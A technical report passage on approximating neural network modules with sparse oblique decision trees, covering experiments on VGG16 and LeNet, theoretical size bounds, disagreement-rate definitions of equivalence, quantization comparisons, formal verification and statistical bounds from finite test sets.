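A tree needs more features to separate similar classes. The Fashion MNIST tree has 1,298 nonzero parameters. Its test for separating coats from shirts uses 193 of the 400 features, six times as many as its test for sneakers and bags. For VGG16, reducing the tree from 4,423 features to 1,366 added less than 0.3 percentage points to the error, but reducing it further to 408 added another 1.7 points.

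Axis-aligned trees do far worse on the same features. For VGG16, CART produced a tree with 1,381 nodes, a depth of 54 and a test error of 21.2%. CART differs from TAO in both the type of test at each node and the training algorithm, but the Fashion MNIST experiments separate these effects. TAO's best axis-aligned tree there has 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%, compared with 23.4% for CART's. The better algorithm reduced the error by less than two percentage points, and switching to oblique tests reduced it by another ten.

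### How much of the work the features do

As another control for the VGG16 result, Hada and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the 8,192 features. It computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest. Its test error was 8.04%, which is only a few more misclassified images than the tree. The convolutional layers must therefore already arrange these photographs so that flat boundaries nearly separate the classes, and this is the main reason a small tree can imitate the module that follows. That module has 50 million parameters but lowers the error by only a little over one point compared with the linear classifier.

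The tree's advantage over the linear classifier is that it needs fewer features. When Hada and colleagues forced the linear classifier to be about as sparse as the tree, its error rose to 9.84%.

Whether a sparse tree works also depends on how the network stores information. The same information could have been spread over all the neurons, and then every test would need most of them. To check this, Hada and colleagues rotated the features by multiplying each feature vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes all 8,192 features without losing information. In two dimensions, for example, the mixed features could be u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A test that used only z₁ would then need both u and v, because z₁ = (u + v)/√2.

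An oblique tree with no limit on its weights can undo the rotation, because (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z for every weight vector w. Without a sparsity penalty, the rotation therefore didn't change the test error. With λ = 1, the error was still 7.91%, but the tree used all 8,192 features instead of 1,366. Raising λ made no difference over a wide range, until at λ = 45 the tree suddenly became sparse, with 335 features, and its error rose to 11.3%.

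This should be compared with the 9.56% of the original tree with 408 features, since sparsity also worsens the result on the unrotated features. By that comparison, mixing makes the result a little under two points worse. The tree's failure to become sparse gradually is probably the stronger evidence that small groups of individual neurons carry the information about each class in the original network.

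Hada and colleagues infer that the cause must be the network's training, not its architecture, because the fully connected layers could absorb a rotation just as the tree can. This does not seem to follow, because the architecture already favours the directions of individual neurons. The features come out of ReLUs, which act on each neuron separately and never output a negative number, whereas rotated features are often negative. There is less reason to expect sparse tests to work on a layer that does not end in such a function.

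All these networks are small and old. LeNet dates from the 1990s and VGG16 from 2014, and the VGG16 experiment used only 16 of the original network's 1,000 classes. A tree with one label per leaf needs at least one leaf per class, so a tree for the full network would need at least 1,999 nodes. In slides from October 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán list probing language models with sparse oblique trees as future work. Recent experiments on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, used other substitutes instead of small, readable trees. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) uses tree-structured neural layers, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) uses linear maps, and *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) uses simpler sequence models.

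### Diagonal boundaries

An axis-aligned tree grows quickly when the boundary is diagonal, as in the toy module from the introduction, which outputs "9" when z₁ ≥ z₂ and "4" otherwise. If the square has sides of length 1, a tree that cuts it into k vertical strips, with one threshold on z₂ in the middle of each strip's stretch of the diagonal, gets two triangles wrong per strip. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²), so the total error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k). The tree needs 2k − 1 tests. With 25 strips the error is 1%, as mentioned in the introduction, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250 strips and 499 tests.

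No axis-aligned tree can do better with the same number of leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the diagonal runs through that rectangle from (a, a) to (b, b), the rectangle contains the square between these two corners, and the diagonal cuts the square into two triangles of area (b − a)²/2. The module outputs "9" in one triangle and "4" in the other, so the leaf is wrong on at least one of them, whichever label it has.

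The lengths b − a of all the leaves add up to 1. With L leaves, the sum of the squared lengths is smallest when every length is 1/L, so the total error is at least L × 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L). Getting the error down to 1% therefore takes at least 50 leaves, which is the number the 25 strips use.

With more features, the staircase becomes a surface made of small boxes, and the number of leaves needed rises steeply. Halving the error takes about twice as many leaves when the boundary is diagonal in two features, four times as many with three features and 512 times as many with ten. In the Fashion MNIST tree, even the sparsest test combines 32 features.

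Real feature vectors fill only a small part of the space, so these counts don't carry over directly to trained networks. In practice, an axis-aligned tree runs out of training examples first. CART's tree for VGG16 has 691 leaves for 16,000 training images, or about 23 images per leaf. It misclassifies 1.97% of the training images but 21.2% of the test images. The tree has enough leaves to fit the training data with axis-aligned boundaries, but most of those boundaries are in the wrong place for new images.

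A tree with oblique tests can still need more than one node, because a module's boundary can be curved or have many flat pieces. In a two-feature example from Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's slides, an axis-aligned tree with 15 leaves has an error of 4%, and an oblique tree with 5 leaves has an error of 2%.

### Parity

Some functions require a very large axis-aligned tree. One is the parity of n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any axis-aligned tree that computes parity correctly has at least 2ⁿ leaves.

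A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves to compute the parity of n bits, which is 1,048,576 leaves for 20 bits. If the path to a leaf never tests bit i, then flipping bit i in an input that reaches the leaf gives a second input that reaches the same leaf and gets the same answer. But flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the leaf is wrong about one of the two inputs. In a correct tree, the path to every leaf that some input reaches must therefore test all n bits, which means that only one input can reach it. Since there are 2ⁿ inputs, the tree needs that many leaves.

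Accepting some errors hardly helps. A leaf that leaves any bit untested gives the right answer for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with n input bits and L leaves is therefore right at most 1/2 + L/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the time. With 20 bits and 1,000 leaves, this is 50.05%.

A small neural network, however, can compute parity. Let s be the number of bits that are 1. The sum ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … alternates between 0 and 1 as s goes up by one, so it equals the parity. For 20 bits, one hidden layer of 20 neurons is enough. So even a tiny module can have no axis-aligned tree of reasonable size.

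An oblique tree can also count the ones. It needs only 20 tests, s ≥ 1 through s ≥ 20, and 21 leaves. If it searches by halving the range, no input passes through more than five tests. However, each test uses all 20 features. If a test may use at most five, the tree can count the ones in each of four groups of five bits in turn. Each group has six possible counts, so this tree has 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves. Making the tests sparser to keep them readable can therefore make the tree much larger.

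The features of an image classifier are unlikely to combine like parity, and the linear classifier's 8.04% shows that VGG16's don't. The parity example matters more for modules that carry out an exact calculation on their inputs.

### Failing to find a tree that exists

A poor fit doesn't prove that no small tree can imitate a module, because the training algorithm may have missed one. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) derives a convergence rate for a more thorough search and shows that, if the right tests each combine s₀ of p features, reaching that rate takes a running time at least proportional to the number of ways to choose s₀ features from p. There are about 85 million ways to choose three of LeNet's 800 features, and about 92 billion ways to choose three of VGG16's 8,192.

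TAO avoids this search but can stop at a local optimum, so if it fails on a module, a small tree for that module may still exist. The successes with VGG16 and LeNet show that small trees do exist for the modules replaced in those networks.

### Why constant leaves suit class labels

The trees so far have had to output a class label. When a module outputs a list of numbers, as modules from the middle of a network do, a tree with a constant answer in each leaf is at a disadvantage, even with oblique tests.

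A module that chooses between ten digits has only ten possible outputs. Large regions of feature space share the same output, and a leaf that covers part of such a region matches the module exactly there. All the tree's errors come from misplaced boundaries. When the module's output varies continuously, a leaf is slightly wrong almost everywhere, because the module's output changes within the leaf while the tree's stays constant.

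A tree also has only as many different outputs as it has leaves. If a single output varies between 0 and 1 and the tree has to stay within 0.05 of it, each leaf can cover an interval of length 0.1, so ten leaves are enough. Two outputs that vary independently require 100 leaves, and ten such outputs require ten billion. Actual activations depend on one another, so the real number would be lower, but a small tree would still approximate them very crudely.

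Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán point out that TAO can also train trees whose leaves contain linear functions. Such a leaf can approximate an output that varies among the inputs reaching it. But if the module were LeNet's first fully connected layer, a linear function from its 800 input features to its 500 outputs would have 400,000 weights, as many as the layer itself. Each leaf would therefore have to be very sparse for the tree to explain anything.

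### When the network already computes a tree

Some networks may have implicitly learned a small decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation*, by Enric Boix-Adserà, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that can recover such a tree, and a theorem with the exact conditions under which this works.

In the theorem, an input x is a list of d bits, and each node of the tree tests one bit. The tree has s nodes and depth r, and the network gives the tree's answer for every input. Write φ(x) for the activations of all m neurons inside the network. Each node of the tree corresponds to a statement that is true for exactly those inputs that reach it, such as "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1". The condition is that every such statement is a linear function of the activations. In other words, there is a list of weights w such that

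w·φ(x) = 1 if the statement is true of x, and 0 if it is false,

and the length of w is at most some bound τ. A network with a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) meets the condition for the example, because this neuron is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The weight vector just has to pick it out.

In its first phase, the algorithm builds a list of statements, starting from the root, where the statement is always true. It checks each candidate with a linear probe, by fitting a weighted sum of the activations to the statement's truth value on sample inputs. It discards candidates that fit poorly, keeps the rest, and creates new candidates by adding one more bit to each statement it keeps. In the second phase, it uses dynamic programming to assemble the surviving statements into the tree that agrees best with the network.

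The list could in principle become too long to handle, since there are about 2.5 billion statements about at most five of 100 bits. The main step of the proof shows that if no activation vector is longer than B, at most 2³ᵏ⁺⁴τ²B² statements about k bits can pass the probe. The weights have to be bounded because this limit depends on B.

When all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, the number of bits, the number of neurons, τ, B and the required accuracy. For other input distributions, the running time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth, so in those cases the algorithm is efficient only for trees that are shallow relative to their size.

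The algorithm needs the network's activations because finding the tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard. The teacher-student method does not use activations such as the 500 between the features and the output in LeNet's module, although they might help identify which tests to try.

To test the algorithm, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees over 100 bits at each depth from 2 to 5, trained a network on each tree's outputs, and then extracted a tree from each network. At depth 4, the algorithm recovered all five trees with about 94,000 probes each, less than 0.2% of the possible statements. At depth 5, with about 540,000 probes, four of the extracted trees were right on every input and the fifth on 97%. When the algorithm kept only ten statements at each step, accuracy at depth 5 fell to between 69% and 81%.

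So networks trained on the outputs of a small tree seem to meet the linearity condition. But the theorem assumes that the module computes a small tree, and a module like VGG16's may not. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree represents. The theorem also covers only binary inputs and tests on single bits, so applying it to a module with real-valued features and oblique tests would take further work.

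### Training the network to suit a tree

If no small tree fits a network, one option is to train the network with tree regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the network is hard for a small tree to imitate. At intervals during training, the procedure fits an axis-aligned tree to the network's current outputs and measures the average number of tests an input passes through. The penalty grows with this average.

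The average path length has no gradient, because it comes from running CART. The standard solution is to train a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights, and use that prediction's gradient. The second network must be retrained as the first changes, and each new training example requires fitting another tree.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training a network to match one small tree on all inputs often made it either inaccurate or no simpler than before. They therefore divided the inputs into regions, such as intensive-care patients grouped by how ill they were, gave each region its own tree, and penalised the regions whose trees had the longest paths.

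Across six data sets, the fidelity of these trees averaged 89%, ranging from 87.6% to 91.0%. The trees and the network disagreed on about one example in nine, even though each network had several trees to imitate it. Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from the trees on difficult examples, where it can use its greater flexibility. They note that a stronger penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but lowers accuracy. Still, 89% is far too low to call a tree equivalent to the network.

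The method is also slow. On the intensive-care data, an ordinary network took 2.4 seconds per pass through the training set. Regional tree regularization with five regions added 6.6 seconds to generate examples for the path-length predictors and 39.9 seconds to train the predictors, although the user chooses how often to retrain them.

In *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) got usable results from the original, single-tree version on only three of eight data sets, and on those it took 30 to 70 times as long as their own method.

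Their method never fits a tree during training. It adds two penalties on the weight matrix W of each layer:

λ₁ ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ ‖WᵀW − I‖₁.

The L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each neuron depends on few inputs. Its boundary then runs nearly parallel to the axes, and an axis-aligned tree can follow it. Used alone, the L1 penalty could leave many neurons with almost the same weights. The other penalty prevents this by keeping the neurons' weight vectors close to perpendicular (I is the identity matrix).

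Schaaf and colleagues measured the fidelity of trees fitted to networks trained with and without these penalties. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 98% without the penalties and from 90% to 99% with them. The largest gain, from 81% to 92%, was on hospital records of diabetes patients. The penalties did not help on a toy problem with a parabolic boundary in two features, probably because such a curve cannot be made to run along the axes.

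High fidelity is easy to reach if the network is made simple enough. One network for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, trained with strong penalties, yielded a tree that tests only whether the mushroom has no smell. Schaaf and colleagues concede that people can learn hardly anything useful about the problem from such a tree.

Both methods also change the network that the tree is supposed to explain, so they are of no use for understanding a network already in service. Both groups worked with whole networks on tabular data, not with modules inside an image classifier. A compromise would be to freeze F and retrain only the module with such a penalty, which would leave the original features unchanged, but neither group tried this.

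## What approximate functional equivalence means

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call a tree approximately functionally equivalent to a module if its predictions are "identical or very close" to the module's on the training and test sets. In a footnote, they add that the tree does not have to be the same mathematical function as the module. They think requiring the same function would be too strict, because real data fill only a tiny part of the input space. The definition does not specify how to compare two predictions or give a number for "very close", so anyone testing such a claim has to choose both.

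### A disagreement rate below a tolerance

A more precise version uses the disagreement rate, which is the probability that the tree and the module give different answers on an input drawn from some distribution D:

d = Pr[T(F(x)) ≠ M(F(x))], with x drawn from D.

The tree is approximately functionally equivalent to the module M on D, within a tolerance ε, if d ≤ ε. When M is the last part of the network, d also measures how often the hybrid's output differs from the network's. The value of d does not depend on the true labels.

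The distribution matters because the same two functions can agree perfectly on one set of inputs and poorly on another. The toy module from the introduction and its axis-aligned tree with three tests disagree on an eighth of inputs spread evenly over the square. All the disagreements occur where z₁ and z₂ differ by at most 1. If F only produced features that differ by more than 1, the disagreement rate would be zero. If it only produced features that differ by less than 1, spread evenly over that band, the rate would be 2/7, or about 29%.

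How small ε should be depends on the use. LeNet misclassifies only 0.61% of the MNIST test images, so with a tolerance of 1%, a tree's output could differ from the network's more often than the network is wrong.

A low average disagreement rate can also hide a failure on one kind of input. Suppose a tree for the 16 classes of photographs matched VGG16 except that it never output "goldfish". Each class makes up a sixteenth of the images, so the tree would disagree with VGG16 on only about 6% of them, but it would do so on every photograph that VGG16 calls a goldfish.

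The formula above compares class labels, which suits trees with one label per leaf. If the outputs are probabilities, the definition needs a distance between them instead.

### Similar error rates leave the disagreement open

Hada and colleagues expect their VGG16 tree to be a good mimic because its error is very close to the network's. However, two models that are each wrong on 7% of the images could be wrong on the same images or on entirely different ones.

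Write e_M for the network's error rate and e_T for the hybrid's, both on the same images. Let b be the share of images that both get wrong, and s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. The sum e_M + e_T counts the images in b twice, so at least one of the two is wrong on a share e_M + e_T − b. They disagree on all of these images except the ones in s:

d = e_M + e_T − b − s.

The disagreement is largest when the two share no mistakes, so that b and s are both zero. It is smallest when the less accurate model repeats every mistake of the other with the same wrong answer, so that b and s both equal the smaller error rate. Therefore

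|e_M − e_T| ≤ d ≤ e_M + e_T.

| Hybrid | Network test error | Hybrid test error | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 16 ImageNet classes | 6.79% | 7.90% | 1.11% | 14.69% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.61% | 1.67% | 1.06% | 2.28% |
| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | about 10.7% | 11.7% | about 1% | about 22% |

The published error rates for VGG16 are consistent with the hybrid changing anywhere from about 36 to about 470 of the network's answers on the 3,200 test images. The range for MNIST is much narrower because both models are rarely wrong. But the hybrid still gives a different answer from the network on at least 106 of the 10,000 test images, more than the 61 that the network misclassifies.

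The formula also shows how much the errors must overlap for good agreement. For the VGG16 disagreement to be at most 5%, b + s must be at least 9.69%. Since s can't exceed b, the tree must be wrong on at least 71% of the images the network gets wrong. If their errors were independent, b would be only about 0.5% and the disagreement would be above 13%. The true disagreement is probably well below that, because ambiguous photographs are hard for both.

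Hada and colleagues compared the tree's predictions directly with the network's, but the main text shows the result only as a colour-coded confusion matrix. Each row is a class that the network predicts, each column is a class that the tree predicts, and the colour runs from blue for 0 to yellow for 1. They describe the predictions as "almost identical", and the matrix looks like a clean yellow diagonal, but it would look much the same if the tree disagreed with the network on 8% of the images in a row. If those images were spread evenly over the other 15 classes, each cell would hold about 0.5%, which looks the same as zero. The matrix comparing the network with the true labels also looks like a clean diagonal, although 6.79% of its images lie off it.

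Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also state that their tree meets the definition. They support this with the difference in error of about one percentage point, and they report no agreement rate in the main text.

On the training images, the error rates narrow the possible disagreement between tree and network much further. The VGG16 tree makes no training errors, so it disagrees with the network on exactly the 0.2% of images that the network gets wrong. The MNIST tree has a training error of 1.28% and the network 0.005%, so they must disagree on between 1.27% and 1.29% of the images. These rates are low, but they come from the images that TAO used to build the trees.

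Craven and Shavlik's results with TREPAN indicate where in the range a real tree might fall. Across their four problems, the disagreement was two to five times the gap in accuracy. Their networks were tiny and their trees were of a different kind, so the ratio may not carry over to VGG16, but it suggests that the lowest value in the table is too optimistic.

### Changed answers at unchanged accuracy

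Engineers who compress a network face the same problem. Quantization, a common method, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. The compressed network is supposed to replace the original without anyone noticing, and engineers usually check this by comparing the two networks' accuracies.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with their originals, question by question. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise that share by 20–40% on multiple-choice questions.

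The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random disturbance might be expected to spoil more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. A small disturbance changes the answer only if the margin is small, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on an exam with four options per question, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly one chance in three of becoming right, and in practice somewhat more, so the number of right answers hardly changes.

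Image classifiers behave the same way. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran the network ResNet-50 on 7,854 photographs before and after converting it to 8-bit numbers. With one standard conversion tool, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but about 320 answers (4.07%) changed. Of these, 102 corrected a mistake, 114 introduced one, and about 104 replaced one wrong answer with another. As a control, Rane tested 34 conversions at full 32-bit precision, across five models, and none changed any answers.

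In Rane's results, the rate also depends strongly on the choice of inputs. Another 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 2.42% of the answers on the full set of photographs. On 200 images that Rane selected because the original network's margins were smallest there, it changed 51 answers, or 25.5%.

The share of individual decisions on which models with similar accuracy differ varies widely. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that quantization changed 1.21% of the decisions of one reward model, a model that scores the answers of other AI models, and 3.02% of another's, with no statistically detectable change in accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two compression methods produced accuracies of 74.28% and 73.70%, yet on 17.66% of the items one was right and the other wrong.

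Unlike a quantized network, a tree doesn't keep the original network's layers or approximate its weights. A one-point gap in error is therefore even weaker evidence that the tree's individual answers match the original's.

### Trees that match the network exactly

Exact equivalence means giving the same output on every possible input. For any network made of ReLUs, a decision tree with this property exists, and for a very small network one can work it out by hand. Take a module with two hidden neurons,

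h₁ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) and h₂ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 4),

and a score s = h₁ − h₂ − 1. The module outputs "9" if s ≥ 0 and "4" otherwise. Each neuron is either on, and passes its sum through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. That gives four cases, and in each of them s is a simple linear expression:

| Is z₁ − z₂ > 0? | Is z₁ + z₂ > 4? | s | Module's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | "4" |
| no | yes | 3 − z₁ − z₂ | "4", because z₁ + z₂ is above 4 |
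| yes | no | z₁ − z₂ − 1 | "9" if z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1, otherwise "4" |
| yes | yes | 3 − 2z₂ | "9" if z₂ ≤ 1.5, otherwise "4" |

The resulting tree has four tests and five leaves. Its root tests z₁ − z₂ > 0, and inputs that fail go to a leaf "4". The others reach the test z₁ + z₂ > 4. Inputs that pass it have one last test, z₂ ≤ 1.5, and inputs that fail it have z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1 instead. For the input (3, 2), both neurons output 1, so s = −1 and the module outputs "4". In the tree, (3, 2) passes the first two tests, fails z₂ ≤ 1.5 and also ends at "4".

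Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extends this construction to networks with many layers. A ReLU multiplies its sum by either 1 or 0. Let a be the list of these ones and zeros for the first hidden layer, and W₁ and W₂ the weights of the first two layers. Leaving out the biases, the sums in the second layer are

W₂ · diag(a) · W₁ · z,

where diag(a) is the matrix that keeps the active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Once the tree has tested which first-layer neurons are on, a is fixed, and each sum in the second layer is an ordinary weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree can therefore test those sums too, and so on through the network. Every hidden neuron adds one level, so n hidden neurons give a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves, each of which holds a linear function.

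The tree's size soon becomes a problem. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 filters leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Many branches may be impossible to reach, and removing them does not change the tree's output. For a small network trained to compute y = x², with two hidden layers of two neurons each, the full tree has 16 leaves. But if x < −1.16, then x < 0.32 must also be true, so the second test is redundant. After such branches are removed, five leaves remain, each with its own straight line. The breakpoints between these lines are not symmetric around zero, which shows that the network has not learned the symmetry of x².

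The module that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán replaced is far too big for this. Its parameter count of 59,134 is consistent with hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons and an output layer of 10. Those 204 hidden neurons have up to 2²⁰⁴ activation patterns, or about 2.6 × 10⁶¹, while the fitted tree has 12 leaves. Merging leaves with the same label could shrink the exact tree, as it did in the example with two neurons, but it could not produce the fitted tree, because the hybrid and the network differ on at least about 1% of the test images.

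RENTT, the algorithm in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoids most of the branches by running a data set through the network, recording which activation patterns occur and building only the branches for those patterns. The number of patterns can't exceed the number of examples, so 60,000 training images need at most 60,000 leaves. On the examples in that data set, the tree's outputs equal the network's up to rounding.

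If a new input switches the neurons on and off in a combination that none of those examples produced, the tree has no branch for it. With 204 neurons, this may well happen for many new images. According to the paper, RENTT could add the missing branch, but this would require keeping the original network. A fitted tree, by contrast, gives an answer on every input, but that answer may differ from the module's.

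RENTT is exact only for piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and its current implementation handles only fully connected networks. ReLU versions of the modules in this report's image classifiers meet both conditions, but they might still need too much memory. Extrapolating from smaller networks, the paper estimates that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would require 31 to 630 gigabytes. Even when an exact tree fits in memory, its tests combine many features, and the paper acknowledges that such trees are too complex to understand directly. A tree with 12 leaves is easier to understand, which is the reason to accept a small disagreement rate.

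### Labels, probabilities and the largest difference

Two models can give the same label on every possible input and still have very different outputs. For example, suppose a copy of a module M has last-layer weights and biases ten times smaller. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, the label never changes, and the disagreement rate is zero under any input distribution. But if M gives two classes the scores 5 and 0, softmax produces probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the copy's scores of 0.5 and 0 produce 0.62 and 0.38. A system that passes an image to a person whenever the top probability is below 0.9 would pass this one on if it used the copy, but not if it used M.

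The label can also change when the probabilities change only slightly. Rane describes a photograph to which ResNet-50 gave a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. After the network was converted to 8 bits, the probabilities were 0.12 and 0.16, so the label changed to cocker spaniel.

A common measure of the distance between two lists of probabilities p and q is the total variation,

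TV(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. It is 0.37 for the two modules with the same labels. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, reports the average of this distance next to the share of changed labels, because it registers changes too small to alter any label. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with separate names for the two kinds of agreement, "label loyalty" and "probability loyalty", in 2021.

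The margin connects the two measures. No single probability can change by more than the total variation, so the leading class's lead over any other class can shrink by at most twice that amount. The label can therefore change only if the total variation is at least half the margin. If the total variation between the substitute's probabilities and the module's never exceeds 0.05, the substitute can change the label only where the module's margin is 0.1 or less.

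Measures based on probabilities work poorly for trees with a single label in each leaf. Such a leaf in effect assigns its label a probability of 1. If the module gives the same label a probability of 0.51, the total variation is 0.49, even though the two agree. Another popular measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio pₖ/qₖ over the module's probabilities. It is infinite here because the tree gives the other classes a probability of zero. Dutta and colleagues' recommendation of this divergence for compressed models therefore doesn't extend to trees with label leaves, although on their exam questions it ranked the models almost exactly as the share of changed answers did.

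A stricter standard uses the largest difference over all inputs in some region instead of an average. A hard tree cannot do well on this either. Suppose two neighbouring leaves have the labels "4" and "9". At the boundary between them, the tree's probability for "9" jumps from 0 to 1. The module's probability p for "9" changes smoothly, so it is nearly the same on both sides. The tree is therefore off by about p on one side and by about 1 − p on the other, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. So the largest difference over a region that contains such a boundary is at least 0.5, however good the fit is elsewhere.

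The equivalence claimed for the trees of Hada and colleagues and of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán is therefore best understood as being about labels. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's notation leaves this open, because they require the distance ‖y′ₙ − T(zₙ)‖ to be very small but allow a network's output to be either a label or a distribution over labels.

### What formal checkers can prove

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. A checker takes two networks and a region of inputs, and tries to prove that they are equivalent everywhere in that region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, set out two versions of the property:

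- ε-equivalence: the outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region.
- Top-1 equivalence: the class with the highest score is the same on every input in the region.

In these definitions ε limits the size of a difference, while in the definition of approximate functional equivalence above it limits how often a difference occurs.

Earlier work had shown that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. In both cases, a counterexample is easy to check once someone has found it, but no known method can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case.

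Practical tools compute bounds instead of trying every case. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, goes through both networks layer by layer and bounds the difference between corresponding neurons. This works well when one network is a pruned copy of the other, because the differences start small. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier tools in eight of nine comparisons. For Top-1 equivalence, tracking the differences did not help, and Teuber and colleagues give theoretical reasons why it can't in general. They therefore propose a weaker property that takes the network's confidence into account and can be proved for larger parts of the input space.

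Bounds of this kind can be too loose. If the checker proves that the difference stays below a limit, the result is certain, but if it fails, the violation it reports may not exist. The usual remedy is to split the problem into smaller cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and check each separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare one network's outputs on two similar inputs, but still describes proofs that relate several runs of a network as "much underexplored".

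Such tools can handle only small networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) mentions a comparison of two digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs in total. For tools that check the program code of a single network, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof for a language model with 12 billion parameters in about 350 seconds, but that proof concerns two implementations of the same model. Comparing a tree with a module is much harder because they are two different learned functions.

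A tree has no layers to match with the module's, so VeryDiff's method doesn't carry over directly. But the tree has few leaves, so each can be checked separately. The tests on the path to a leaf confine z to a region with flat sides. The tree matches the module there if no z in the region gives another class a higher score than the leaf's label, and checking this is a standard verification problem that involves only the module. A tree with 12 leaves and ten classes requires 12 × 9 = 108 such checks, one for each leaf and each class other than its label.

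None of the three fitted trees is Top-1 equivalent to the module over the whole feature space. Their error rates differ from the module's, so each tree must disagree with the module on some test images, and each of these images is a counterexample. A checker could still prove that a tree and the module agree in part of a leaf's region, for instance at some distance from its boundaries. *SimCert* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee that a compressed network behaves like the original, which is closer to the definition with a tolerance.

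## How much agreement a finite test set can show

An engineer cannot check every input that the distribution D could produce, and so must estimate the disagreement rate d from a finite set of held-out images. The estimate can be off by chance, and it tends to be too low if the engineer also used those images to build or choose the tree.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the engineer fixes the tree first and then draws n images independently from D. Each image is a trial with two possible outcomes, agreement or disagreement, and the probability of disagreement is d every time. The number of disagreements X then follows the binomial distribution:

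Pr[X = k] = C(n, k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, works back from an observed count to d. As Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, it contains every value of d that a binomial test would not reject. After x disagreements, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of d at which x or fewer disagreements would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which x or more would have that probability. A claim of equivalence needs only an upper limit, so the engineer can use the full 5% there. The resulting one-sided bound, d_U, is the value of d that solves

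Pr[X ≤ x] = 0.05.

An engineer who repeated this many times with new images would get a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of cases.

Suppose a tree disagreed with VGG16 on 100 of the 3,200 test images, or 3.1%. The 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from 2.55% to 3.79%, and the one-sided upper bound is 3.68%. The interval narrows slowly as the test set grows. By Thulin's sample-size formula, an interval half a percentage point wide would require about 19,000 images.

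With no disagreements, the equation becomes (1 − d_U)ⁿ = 0.05, so d_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples of more than 30, with the warning that zero cases do not show that a treatment is free of the effect.

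| Images without a disagreement | 95% upper bound on d |
|---|---|
| 200 (one class of the VGG16 test set) | 1.5% |
| 3,200 (the whole VGG16 test set) | 0.09% |
| 10,000 (the MNIST test set) | 0.03% |

These are one-sided bounds. The upper limits of the two-sided intervals are about a quarter higher. The usual margin-of-error formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), is useless here because it gives a margin of zero when the observed rate p is 0, however few images the engineer checked.

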